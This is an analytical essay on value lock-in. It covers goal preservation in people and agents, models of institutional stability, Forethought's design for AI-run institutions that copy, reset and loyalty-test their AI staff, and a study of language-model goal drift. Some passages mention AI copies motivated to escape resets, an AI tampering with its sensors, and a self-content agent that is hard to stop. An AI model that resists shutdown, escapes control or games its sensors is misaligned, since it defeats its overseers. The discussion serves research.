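Suppose two equally strong rulers share land with room for 100 buildings. One wants churches and the other wants libraries. A war would destroy half the land and give the winner the rest, so the first ruler can expect 25 churches from fighting. If both rulers changed their goals to value churches and libraries equally, and each could verify the other's change, they would have nothing to fight about. They could then build 50 of each, so changing goals would get the first ruler twice as many churches as war would.

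Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals:

- Others can see its goals and will deal with it only if they trust it. It might then adopt keeping its promises as a final goal.
- Others care what its goals are, and it wants to please or frustrate them.
- It has goals about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that acts from compassion.
- Storing part of its goals costs more than that part is worth. An agent might delete detailed preferences about a situation that will almost certainly never arise.

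Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, add that an AGI might change its goals to resist blackmail. No one can blackmail a ruler by threatening to burn his churches if he has stopped caring about them. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives Omohundro's own exceptions. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated one might agree to keep only some of its original goals to avoid destruction.

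Most of these exceptions involve an agent that needs something from others or fears them. A ruler still gaining power is in that position, and he may have to make promises and mean them. But a dominant institution has no rival to bargain with or credible threat to fear, so the exceptions apply least to the kind of actor the lock-in argument is about.

### Wishes that lapse

Some desires give nobody a reason to preserve them. A man who wants to go swimming this evening usually wants to swim only if he still feels like it then, so he loses nothing if the desire goes away at noon. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes such desires as conditional on their own persistence. A ruler's desire to hunt may be conditional in this way, but his desire that heretics not exist probably isn't.

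This distinction helps with a recent dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality, which means taking suitable means to one's ends, does not require people to keep their goals. In one example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. She drops the goal on Monday night and declines a friend's cake on Tuesday. There was no cake to eat on Monday, and she no longer had the goal on Tuesday, so she never failed to pursue a goal she had. In *How it could not be instrumental to preserve any goal*, Southan grants that keeping a goal normally makes achieving it more likely, and denies only that dropping it is irrational.

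A critic in an online discussion, also titled *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic argues that Marian errs when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall then and is rejecting something she needs to get one.

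The cake example favors Southan's side because a wish for cake usually ends when the appetite does. Marian seems to want the wall to be blue whether or not she goes on wanting it, so her failure to press the button looks much more like a mistake. A ruler's political aims are usually more like Marian's wish than the wish for cake. In any case, lock-in depends on what rulers would do, not on whether doing otherwise would be irrational. Southan's concession is enough to make a general tendency to preserve goals plausible.

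In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow applies decision theory to agents whose basic desires are chosen at random. He finds that they are biased towards preserving their desires and towards having more choices later. These biases are compatible, because a ruler can keep the same goals while leaving himself as many ways to pursue them as possible.

### Binding one's older self

*Reasons and Persons* also contains the best-known human case of goal preservation. A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased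 to exist and of the man asking as a corrupted later self. Parfit thinks that if the husband did ask in middle age, his wife could reasonably feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he no longer exists.

The nobleman judges the future by his present goals, foresees that his older self may not share them, and takes precautions. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, gives marriage vows and company bylaws as everyday examples of such precautions.

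Some evidence suggests that ordinary people share the nobleman's view of himself. *The Essential Moral Self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) found that people think a change in someone's moral traits alters who that person is more than memory loss does. *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) found that young people were much less willing to take a drug that would make them kinder than one that would improve their memory or alertness. They may have been protecting their values, or thought they were already kind enough.

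But the nobleman assumes that if he changes, it will be for the worse. Suppose that by 50 he has watched peasants on a neighbouring estate lose their new land to moneylenders, and he now wants to lease his land on secure terms instead of giving it away. His final goal is still the welfare of the peasants. His wife can't easily tell whether he has learned something or found an excuse, and her promise doesn't help her decide. He would have been wiser to ask her to release him if he changed his mind for reasons his younger self would have accepted, though she would then have had to judge those reasons.

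Some people want to change their final goals too. A novice may enter a monastery to care less about herself. Her present goals give her reason to welcome that change, and the argument for goal preservation then gives her reason to keep her aim of becoming a better person. Everitt and colleagues describe how such an aim can fail in an AI system. Suppose a system replaces its utility function with a better estimate whenever it learns more about what it should value. A realistic agent of this kind would have an incentive to stop learning, because its current estimate always gives the highest score to a future run by that same estimate. One solution is to put the uncertainty into the goal, so the system aims at whatever it would conclude is right and treats its current view as its best guess.

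One ruler might want his religion to prevail, while another wants the true religion to prevail and believes it is his. They may govern identically for decades. But if each were offered a way to fix his creed permanently, the second would have a reason to hesitate where the first had a reason to accept, because he could be wrong about which religion is true.

People also have preferences about their preferences, and the two may conflict. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt 1971) describes an addict who craves a drug and wishes he didn't. If he could edit his mind, he would presumably delete the craving and keep the wish. But people don't always act on such wishes. As a young man, Saint Augustine prayed for chastity but asked God not to grant it yet.

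It is hard to predict which preferences a person would preserve. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that humans, like other evolved agents, have no single utility function but a great variety of separate mechanisms that force them to compromise. Tomasik likewise describes the brain as a collection of competing impulses whose strength rises and falls. If so, a person could make permanent whichever impulse was strongest when the technology became available, at the expense of the others. A ruler who had just lost a battle might make his desire for revenge permanent and then be unable to regret it.

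People also sometimes accept a change in their values that they can foresee. Bostrom gives the example of someone who does not particularly like children but decides to have one, knowing that they will come to love the child for its own sake. They might want to become a person who loves somebody like that, or they might want to be a parent and accept the new values as part of that. A revolutionary who starts a family may likewise know that his children will matter more to him than the revolution.

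### Unshakeable convictions

Today we can change our values only clumsily, for example by changing our friends, our reading or our drugs. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely, most clearly if they are digital people. He worries that zealots might give themselves unshakeable faith, that political extremists might make their support for a party irrevocable to prove their loyalty, and that communities might press their members to permanently abhor any view they regard as racist or communist.

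Bostrom treats the impression one makes on others as a reason to change one's goals, but in MacAskill's cases it is a reason to freeze them. If five of a political party's 100 officials make their loyalty permanent, the leader can promote those five without fear of betrayal. The other 95 must compete with them, and anyone who refuses to do the same seems to be keeping open the option of betrayal. All 95 may give in, even if each would have preferred that nobody had started.

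It would then matter a great deal whether the officials were loyal to the leader or to the creed. Officials loyal to the leader will follow him if he changes his mind, while officials loyal to the creed will resist him when he departs from it, much as the nobleman's wife was supposed to resist her husband. A leader who trusts his future self, as most probably do, should prefer personal loyalty.

The argument for goal preservation gives an agent a reason to fix its final goals, but not its beliefs about the world, so it doesn't support the zealot's choice to fix his faith. A man whose final goal is to please God should want to find out whether he is doing it the right way, and certainty would prevent him. Fixing his faith makes sense only if he values the faith itself. Fixed beliefs may also be a handicap in a conflict. A general who cannot doubt that prayer will stop artillery will lose to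 one who wants the same religion to win but can still change his mind about how to fight.

Past rulers have been more interested in fixing other people's convictions than their own. MacAskill notes that Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and that a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed scores of Catholics. Neither queen seems to have worried that she might change her own mind. This fits the evidence that people underestimate how much they will change, and it suggests that many rulers would try to fix the convictions of their heirs and subjects long before they thought of fixing their own.

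### When a group rejects a reform it likes

Most powerful actors are groups, and a group may keep its arrangements fixed even if none of its members wants them fixed. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin 2012) explains how. In its model, each possible constitution gives every group a payoff and determines who can choose the next constitution. The groups care a good deal about the future, so they consider where a reform will eventually lead and reject it if they dislike the final outcome.

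Consider a country with a royal court, merchants and workers, and these yearly payoffs:

| Constitution | Who decides on changes | Court | Merchants | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute rule | Court | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Charter | Merchants | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Votes for all | Workers | 2 | 7 | 6 |

All three groups prefer the charter itself to absolute rule. But under the charter the merchants would decide what happened next, and they would give everyone the vote, perhaps because the workers would help them abolish the court's monopolies. The workers would then keep that system. If the court accepts the charter, it gets 6 a year for a while and then 2 a year forever. If it keeps absolute rule, it gets 5 a year forever. So it refuses the charter, and absolute rule survives.

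The result changes if there is a fourth constitution, in which the workers seize all property and the payoffs are 0 for the court, 1 for the merchants and 8 for the workers. The workers would choose this constitution once everyone had the vote. The merchants foresee this, so under the charter they would no longer extend the vote. The charter is then stable, and the court can safely grant it. A moderate reform may therefore be possible only because a more radical one would be disastrous for the people who could bring it about.

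The court's patience matters too. If the merchants take T years to extend the vote, and the court gives each year a fraction γ of the weight of the year before, the charter is worth granting when

6 − 4γ^T > 5, or γ^T < 1/4.

A court that discounts the future by 3 per cent a year will grant the charter if it expects at least 46 years under it. A king of 60 who cares only about his own lifetime might accept far fewer. If he never aged and discounted the future by 0.1 per cent a year, he would want nearly 1,400 years. Ending ageing could therefore make rulers less willing to reform, even if their values did not change.

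An earlier paper by the same economists, *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), applies similar reasoning to purges. Suppose three members of a junta have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, and any member or group with more than half of the total strength can expel the rest. Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker. The weaker one foresees this and refuses, so all three stay. But if new technology raised the first member's strength from 3 to 10, he would have more than half of the total and could expel both of the others. Advanced AI might shift the balance in this way within a ruling coalition that had been stable for decades.

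These models assume that every group knows what the others want and how they will act, which real juntas often get wrong. They also don't allow for people changing their minds. But they show that resistance to reform is poor evidence of attachment to the existing order. The court in the example isn't attached to absolute rule and resists the charter only because it fears what would follow.

### Reasons to leave things open

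Someone who is unsure of his values may prefer to wait before fixing them. Suppose a ruler thinks his present creed is right with probability p, and expects that a century of study would settle the question. If he waits, he runs a risk r of being overthrown or corrupted first. Fixing the creed now gives the right result with probability p, and waiting gives it with probability 1 − r, so waiting is better whenever r is less than 1 − p. With 70 per cent confidence and a 10 per cent risk, he should wait. With 99.9 per cent confidence, even a 1 per cent risk is too much. This reasoning favours haste among the most overconfident people, and it gives no reason to wait to someone who wants his creed to prevail whether or not it is true.

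Rivals give the powerful more reason to lock in their values. MacAskill notes that failing to do so might seem morally reckless if fascists could take over later, and that a fascist could say the same about liberals. A ruler could in principle secure his power first and examine his values afterwards. MacAskill doubts that many dictators would, because moral progress often depends on having to answer people who disagree, and a dictator can avoid such people.

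Bargaining between factions can also keep a system open. Suppose two factions each value the permanent victory of their own creed at 1, the other's at 0, and an open system at 0.6. If each has an even chance of winning a struggle, fighting is worth at most 0.5 to either of them, so both prefer the open system. A faction with a 90 per cent chance of winning would rather fight, unless the struggle would be very destructive. The motive to keep the system open is therefore strongest while power is evenly balanced, and it could disappear quickly if one side gained a large lead in AI.

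Rulers have often left room for change because they needed their subjects' consent. People may obey a government more willingly if they can hope to replace it, and constitutions that are easy to amend have tended to last longer. A ruler whose soldiers, police and workers were machines would need much less consent. MacAskill adds that rulers who could design new beings could make a population that sincerely approved of the regime.

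Concern for descendants leads some people to want the next generation to form its own preferences and others to want theirs preserved. Jefferson did not want one generation to govern the next. Many parents want their children to make up their own minds, but many others would be heartbroken if their children left the family's religion. Once people can choose their children's dispositions, even parents who want their children to decide for themselves will have to choose how curious, obedient or stubborn to make them.

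### Who would fix their values?

People have the strongest reason to fix their values if they are sure how the world should be and care about it whether or not they will be there to see it. That includes religious and political fanatics, but also someone who wants torture to stay illegal forever. Such people lose a great deal, by their own standards, if a later self or successor thinks differently. People who mainly want to be right have less reason to fix their values. They have good reason to protect their ability to learn and argue, perhaps permanently, but not to fix their present opinions.

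A ruler who wants only comfort and pleasure has little reason to preserve his tastes. MacAskill points out that if people stopped ageing, self-interest would give them a reason to hold on to power indefinitely. But a pleasure-seeker could let his tastes change, or rewrite them to make himself easier to please, as the hedonistic agent does. His regime might last a million years while what he wanted from it changed many times. Everitt and colleagues describe a worse case, in which an agent that has made itself perfectly content cares only about surviving to enjoy that state and is very hard to stop.

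It is unclear which of these types would be most common among the winners of a struggle for power. MacAskill expects would-be global dictators to be unusually narcissistic, ruthless and cruel, so they may care more about themselves than about any ideology. But selfish people can also have preferences about the distant future. A dictator who wants the world to honour his name a million years from now has as much reason to fix that preference as an ideologue has to fix his.

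## Could AI-run institutions carry out a set of values without drift?

A dictator who wants the world to honour his name for a million years has to rely on others, even if he never dies. Human officials have their own ambitions, and they eventually hand over to people who never knew him. The fourth premise of the lock-in argument is that an institution could still carry out his values faithfully. The Forethought report by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describes in detail how this could work. The founders would store their values in minds that can judge new cases, protect these minds from damage, hand the institution's work to aligned AI systems, and consult unchanged copies of the original minds on hard questions.

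### Storing values in minds

Suppose a dictator decrees that every city must have a statue of himself. A thousand years later, most people live in simulated cities on computers, where making a million statues takes no effort. Nobody can tell from the decree whether simulated statues count.

Finnveden and colleagues would store the dictator's wishes in a mind that later officials could question, either an emulation of the dictator or a newly designed AI. The AI would spend a long time with him beforehand, asking how he wanted his decrees applied in thousands of unusual cases, and would keep a large record of what he said and did. It could then estimate what he would have thought about simulated statues. A group could store a rule in the same way, for example by training an AI to judge what counts as preserving democracy.

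One argument for using designed AI rather than emulations of human minds is that human values change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. Such changes probably helped our ancestors, since different desires were useful at different ages. An AI that aimed directly at what its makers trained it to do would have less reason to change in this way.

All this assumes that somebody can align AI. Finnveden and colleagues don't claim that anyone will do so in time, but they argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. AI of about human level would be enough. An institution without rivals could use slow and expensive methods, because it would not have to compete with cheaper, unaligned systems. The AI's values also need not match the founder's exactly. If he expects each generation of heirs to distort his wishes a little, he may prefer an AI that matches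 his values imperfectly but never needs a successor.

### Copies and repairs

Digital storage makes exact copying possible. A memory cell holds a 0 or a 1, so the computer can restore the exact value after a slight disturbance, whereas a photocopy of a photocopy keeps every blemish.

Suppose an institution keeps several copies of its founding mind, compares them once a year, and replaces any that differ from the majority. If each copy goes wrong with probability p = 0.01 between repairs, independently of the others, the probability that most of three copies go wrong is

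3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03 per cent.

With five copies, at least three have to go wrong in the same year, and the probability is roughly 10p³, or 0.001 per cent. Each further pair of copies makes failure about 30 times rarer:

| Copies | Chance that most fail in a given year | Average time until this happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 years |
| 3 | 0.03% | about 3,400 years |
| 5 | 0.001% | about 100,000 years |
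| 7 | 0.00003% | about 3 million years |

With 11 copies, the chance of failure at any time in a million years would be about 0.04 per cent.

These figures are for copies that become corrupted without any obvious sign, so that only a vote among the copies can show which ones to trust. Fires and earthquakes are easier to recover from, because anyone can see which copies are gone and one surviving copy is enough to restore the rest. If five sites each have an independent 1 per cent chance of destruction between repairs, the chance of losing all five is one in ten billion.

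A calculation linked from the Forethought report uses more realistic numbers. It assumes a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) in which each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping per day, roughly the error rate of ordinary computer memory. With five copies of every bit and a repair every day, the chance of even one lasting error in a billion years is about 0.01 per cent. Keeping five copies at each of five sites means storing every bit 25 times. Storing the minds of a few decision-makers this way would cost very little, but an institution that did the same for all its data would use 96 per cent of its storage for spare copies.

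Errors can also occur while a mind is thinking. The remedy is to run each step on several machines and pass on the most common result, an approach that the mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the 1950s. The number of repetitions needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation with a trillion steps needs about twice as many per step as one with a million.

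### When copies fail together

These calculations depend almost entirely on the copies failing independently. If all the copies are in one building, a single meteorite can destroy them all, whether there are three or a thousand.

Suppose that a tenth of the 1 per cent risk comes from causes that affect every copy at once, such as a fault in their shared software. The probability that a majority of the five copies fails is then about 0.1 per cent a year, a hundred times the earlier figure. The institution would last about a thousand years on average, and adding more copies would hardly help. To have a 99 per cent chance of lasting a million years, it would have to reduce the shared risk to about one in 100 million per year.

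Finnveden and colleagues would spread the copies across the Earth, and eventually across space, to protect them against local disasters. Distance doesn't protect against a mistake that all the copies would make in the same circumstances.

Error correction also does nothing to ensure that a mind interprets its values faithfully. It preserves the stored data and makes the program run correctly, but the program may still reach a new conclusion when given a new argument. Five identical copies given the same argument would all change together, without any bit errors. Similarly, the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation in 1896 and rejected it in public schools in 1954, interpreting the same constitutional amendment both times.

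### Applying old values to new cases

An AI that helps run a country for centuries has to learn about new weapons, diseases and customs, and what it learns might change its goals. Human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions mixed up with the rest of what we know, and the values of AI systems may be similar. If so, it might not be possible to prevent drift by storing the AI's goals in a separate file that learning never alters.

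To deal with this, Finnveden and colleagues propose that the institution start a fresh copy of the original judge, which has had no time to drift, for each important decision. The copy still has to learn the facts of the case, and how it learns them could influence its verdict, so the institution would start several copies and brief them differently. In the case of the simulated statues, ten copies might hear the arguments in ten different orders, discuss them together, and advise on how to brief further copies. A majority vote would remove any differences that were effectively random.

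The same method helps to separate drift from a reasonable response to new information. There is reason to suspect drift in any of these circumstances:

1. A better-informed copy wants something that plainly contradicts the original values.
2. A less-informed copy hears an accurate summary of what the better-informed copy wants, and is confident that it breaks a rule it never wanted broken.
3. The verdict depends on something that the copies themselves consider irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments.

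The second sign is not conclusive. A young doctor might be horrified by a summary of what an experienced surgeon does, and be wrong. An institution that always sided with its less-informed judges would be very stable, but it would reject some conclusions its founders would have accepted after hearing the full case.

Most of the institution's staff would only need to want what the judges would recommend, have roughly accurate beliefs about what that was, and ask when they didn't know. They would not need to understand the founders' values in detail. Finnveden and colleagues think this would be easier to check than whether a million systems each held the same complicated values. The arrangement would also let all staff follow a single ruling on an unclear case. But a mistake by the judges would affect everything, so the institution might need several groups of judges who settled their differences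 before issuing a ruling. Other systems would test the staff regularly, and the institution would return most staff to an earlier, tested state after a short period of work.

Finnveden and colleagues regard the claims about storage and about a dominant institution's ability to survive disasters and opponents as solid. They are somewhat less certain about alignment and preventing drift. They know of no credible objection that rules out total stability, but they cannot show that they have found every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate practically all the internal drift it wanted to.

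### When the concepts change

They consider an ontological crisis an especially hard source of drift to handle. An agent's ontology is its stock of concepts for describing the world, and a crisis occurs when new concepts replace the ones used to state its goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) discusses an AI whose goal gives a score to each state of the world as its programmers describe it. If the AI later adopts a better description, it has no scores for the new states until it finds a way to translate the old goal.

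A founder might tell an AI to protect every human soul. If the AI later learns a complete theory of the brain that doesn't include souls, it could take "soul" to mean consciousness, personality or memory, or conclude that there is nothing to protect. These readings may have the same implications for ordinary murder but different ones for whether the AI may delete one of two identical emulations.

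De Blanc mentions that one way to avoid the problem is to define the goal in terms of what the AI perceives, since its sensors can stay the same when its theories change. But the founder cares about souls, not sensor readings, and an AI with a goal defined only by its readings might tamper with its sensors. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes instead to give the AI a specification of certain objects, which it matches to whatever model of the world it has learned. The method is meant to keep AI systems from deluding themselves with false observations, but it might also help a goal survive a change of theory. An AI could recognise "a tall building where people gather to pray" whether it models buildings as solid objects or as clouds of particles. Souls are harder to identify this way, because a specification might match several things or none.

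Asking a stored mind is probably better than translating a formula, because a fresh copy of the founder could learn the new theory and explain what he had cared about. People often keep caring about the same things through such changes. Many ancient thinkers believed that feelings came from the heart, and people didn't stop loving their children when they learned that feelings came from the brain. It is harder when ten fresh copies choose different translations. The institution could keep its policy stable by picking one translation and sticking to it, but the policy would then depend partly on that choice as well as on the founder's values.

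### Flaws that every copy shares

A reader of the report raised a more troubling possibility. Suppose a civilisation has committed itself for ever to producing as much happiness as possible. One of its AI systems finds an argument that a new kind of mind would produce twice as much happiness from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but the civilisation's AI systems are all copies with the same flaw in their reasoning, so they all accept it. The civilisation then rebuilds itself to produce something that isn't happiness, even though nobody has changed their values or miscounted a vote.

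The institution could reduce this risk by using judges of different designs, which would be less likely to share a flaw but also less likely to have exactly the same values. A varied panel may correct the founder's errors but disagree about his goals, whereas exact copies would preserve both. If the panel splits seven to three, it may be hard to tell whether the three have made a mistake or want something else. Variety works best on questions with checkable answers, such as whether a bridge will stand.

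The civilisation could also fix one design of happy mind as its goal and refuse to consider any other. That would protect it against this argument, but the design might be poor, and a clever argument about how best to produce it could still mislead the civilisation.

A filter against dangerous arguments faces a similar difficulty. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could train limited AI systems to recognise arguments that have caused trouble before, and keep its other systems away from them. This should work for known arguments, but to catch new ones the filter would have to detect errors in reasoning that nobody has yet recognised. The institution could instead be unreasonably cautious, giving most AI systems narrow jobs, letting a few work on engineering, and allowing none to do anything that resembled ethics or philosophy.

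### Goals in complicated systems

Tomasik doubts that anyone can easily preserve goals in a complicated system, especially a chaotic one, in which tiny differences grow into large ones. He accepts that a single AI with a precisely written goal may be able to preserve it. But he thinks advanced AI may be more like an economy or an ecosystem, with many parts pursuing their own ends and no overall goal written down. A world government made up of such parts could keep power while its values shifted with its membership. He also thinks computers could make drift faster unless people worked hard to prevent it, because a program's goals are much easier to edit than a brain's.

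Chaos alone does not make control impossible. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees without predicting the weather, by measuring the temperature and correcting any change. The judges in the Forethought scheme would likewise detect and correct changes in values. But a society's values are harder to measure than temperature, because they can change even if each part's goals stay the same. If the army and the treasury both keep their original goals but the army gains influence, the government will pursue different goals, and testing the loyalty of each institution would not reveal the change.

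Self-improvement could also cause drift. Tomasik quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that an AI that rewrites itself a billion times is practically guaranteed to go wrong unless it can prove that each change is safe, because every unproven change carries some chance of failure. If that chance were one in a billion, the AI would have about a 37 per cent chance of making all billion changes without a failure. For a 99 per cent chance, the risk per change would have to be about one in 100 billion. Tomasik doubts that proofs of safety will be available, because the most plausible designs learn in ways that nobody can fully interpret, and each version would have to prove the safety of a successor more intelligent than itself.

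Finnveden and colleagues can reply that an institution run by human-level AI doesn't need a billion rewrites and could stop improving its systems once they were good enough. It might also start out stable enough to last a few decades and use that time to become more stable. Suppose the risk of drift is 1 per cent a year in the first decade and halves every decade after that. The institution then has about an 82 per cent chance of never drifting. But the risk has to keep falling. If it levelled off at one in 10,000 a year, perhaps because of some flaw that every system shared, the institution would probably drift within 10,000 years.

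Tomasik also expects values to drift a great deal before anyone achieves goal preservation. Many forms of life have existed on Earth over billions of years, and he thinks it would be very surprising if the values of twenty-first-century humans were the ones that lasted. A stable institution might therefore preserve the preferences of someone powerful, but not of anyone who is powerful now or when AGI first arrives.

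### Does software grow old?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson argues that immortality does little to keep values stable. He points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members but often change their values, and that software, which never dies, "consistently rots". His explanation is that a system that adapts to one setting tends to become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. For example, a payroll program patched for 30 years to follow every change in tax law may be so tangled that nobody dares to alter it.

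In *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, the computer scientist Lemire (2015) argues that good software improves with age. When he wrote, the core of the Linux operating system had over 20 million lines of code by more than 14,000 programmers, and he considers it thousands of times more flexible than the original, which ran on one family of processors. Programmers can manage something so large because it consists of separate modules. If a phone's sound fails, the fault is probably in the few thousand lines that control sound. Programmers also test each change before adopting it. Lemire thinks that heavily updated software tends to be more robust than software people rarely touch, the opposite of what Hanson's theory predicts. He expects older AI systems to be better at most things than younger ones.

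Hanson replied in *Why Does Software Rot?* by distinguishing a system's architecture from its content, which is whatever people can add or change without disturbing the rest. He thinks systems like Linux have lasted because they kept their core architecture and added content. When a new problem needs a different architecture, programmers usually have to start again. This is plausible, but it makes his theory harder to test, because he can explain any old program that still works well by saying its architecture never needed to change.

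Both mainly discuss whether old software stays useful, and a program can stay useful while its purpose changes. Linux began as one man's tool for his own type of PC and now runs phones and much of the internet, so it is an example of software that has lasted without keeping its original purpose.

A stored judge that never adapts would avoid the kind of rot that Hanson describes. It would be more vulnerable to another kind, which Lemire also describes, in which old programs stop working because everything around them has changed. Programs that imitate old machines can solve the technical part of this problem, as they do for people who still play games from the 1980s. But the judge's knowledge would also be out of date, and the longer the institution lasted, the more each fresh copy would have to learn before it could understand a case. A judge from 1700 would need a long education before ruling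 on the regulation of nuclear power, and that education might change its values.

Tomasik reports that Hanson allows that AI systems might have "protected values", which would be encoded in small, separate parts of the system and stored in many copies. He expects much less internal drift in such systems than in people, but thinks competition would still change which values had the most influence.

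### Copies that look after themselves

Copies of the same saved mind could serve as staff as well as judges. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how a government might fill its army, bureaucracy and police with billions of copies of one trusted emulation. It would test the saved version thoroughly for loyalty and replace each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work. It could also assign a copy to watch each of the other residents.

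As with the copies of Stalin, however, identical values would not guarantee loyalty. An official who knows that a fresh copy will replace him tonight has a reason to escape. Shulman therefore defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims, and he suggests reasons why some people's copies might be willing to. Someone may regard a copy as a continuation of herself, and so see deletion as no worse than forgetting last night's party. In a survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that she dies. A soldier who would die for her country once might also be willing to die for it a hundred million times, as long as other copies continued her projects.

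Even a selfish person may want her copies to be unselfish. If she makes two copies and cares about both equally, she is better off when each cares about the other as much as about itself.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are not enough for coordination and take effort to maintain. Values are fairly unified within brains and small teams, but much less so within species and nations. When the parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may diverge too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. If an organization uses only short-lived copies of a single mind, the one that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist, and nobody may know how to merge what a thousand specialists have learned into one mind. Hanson also thinks that property rights and contracts could provide most of the same benefits, since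 an emulation could agree to the terms of its life, including when that life will end, before anyone created it.

Shulman's method can partly solve the problem of learning. The government could let one copy train for a year, save it again, and make short-lived workers from the new version. But the copy's values could change during that year, and every worker made from it would inherit the change. The government would therefore have to repeat the loyalty tests for each new specialism.

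Hanson's objection counts more against Shulman's prediction that competition would favour superorganisms than against the feasibility of lock-in. A government with capable rivals might fall behind if it relied on inferior specialists and constant testing, but one without rivals could accept a great deal of inefficiency. Finnveden and colleagues, who include Shulman, avoid some of these problems by relying on newly designed AI, whose makers could leave out the desire for self-preservation except where it served the institution.

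### The price of standing still

An institution that could not otherwise prevent drift could avoid its causes. When a dilemma divided the judges, the institution would choose an option that was definitely not catastrophic and leave the question unresolved. It could go further and stop all philosophical inquiry that might change its values. Finnveden and colleagues observe that even an incoherent set of values could survive if nobody was allowed to examine it.

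How much the founders would lose by locking in their values depends on what they wanted. A ruler who wants only churches loses little if philosophy stops, but a society that wants to do whatever is truly right would give up its main aim. If the best achievable future were a hundred times better than anything the founders had thought of, they could still lock in their values at any time, but they would give up 99 per cent of what they might have had.

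An institution might also halt technological change to avoid cases its founders had not considered. Finnveden and colleagues don't expect technology by itself to cause much drift, but new technology is hard to separate from new moral questions. Suppose a democracy has locked in the rule of one person, one vote. If emulation arrives and one citizen makes a thousand copies of himself, the judges must decide whether he now has one vote or a thousand and one. Banning emulation is the simplest way to avoid the question, but the institution would need enough control over everyone else to enforce it.

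Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a stagnant civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years. But the changing Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable for plants and animals within one to two billion years, and a society that stagnated before it could settle space would die with them. A society that stayed stable for trillions of years would need much more technology than we have, so it would have to deal with some of the new questions.

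### The ethics of resetting minds

It would be seriously wrong to return a human mind to an earlier state every day and test it in staged emergencies to see whether it would betray its employer. AI workers might also have interests that matter morally. An institution that replaced a million of them every night would end 365 million short lives a year. Each reset might be a death, though on the view that survival requires only that a similar mind carry on, it might amount to losing a day's memories.

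Finnveden and colleagues leave this open. They suggest that people might be able to design AI systems that resets would not harm, and add that unscrupulous rulers may use the method even if it is harmful. A ruler who cared about his AI workers would have to find a harmless design, reset them less often or accept more drift, while one who did not care could reset them every hour. Unless harmless designs are inexpensive and easy to recognise, indifferent rulers will find it easier than compassionate ones to preserve their values.

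## Do present AI systems keep the goals and values they are given?

Resetting an institution's AI workers preserves the ruler's values only if the workers started with those values, or at least reliably do what he tells them. Nobody has built the AI systems that Finnveden and colleagues describe, but today's language models already carry out long tasks with little supervision, and researchers have started to measure how well these models keep their goals and values.

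A language model is a program trained first to predict text and then to act as a helpful assistant. Its goals can come from training, which leaves it with lasting tendencies such as a reluctance to reveal private data, and from a system prompt, a set of standing instructions written by whoever deploys it.

An AI system can keep its own values without keeping those of its principal, the person it acts for. Suppose a dictator orders an AI tax collector to falsify the accounts. If it refuses because training has made it scrupulously honest, it has kept its own values but not his. If it obeys, and would obey anyone else who got hold of the system prompt, it will serve his preferences only as long as he controls the prompt. He can rely on it after his death only if its own values match his and don't change.

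### Keeping one goal through a long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They gave each model a goal in its system prompt, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Each round represented three months of trading. The model then received news stories and emails from clients and staff in favour of a competing goal, such as profit, but no direct instruction to change course. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

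The drift score compared each model's investments under pressure with those it made when left alone. A model that put 80 per cent of its budget into suitable shares when left alone, but 60 per cent under pressure, scored 0.2. All four models drifted, and when the goal was profit and the pressure was for lower emissions, their scores after 30 rounds ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, with the two more capable models drifting furthest. When the goal and the pressure were swapped, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Drift fell sharply when the system prompt also told the model that its assigned goal was its only one and that it should ignore the other completely.

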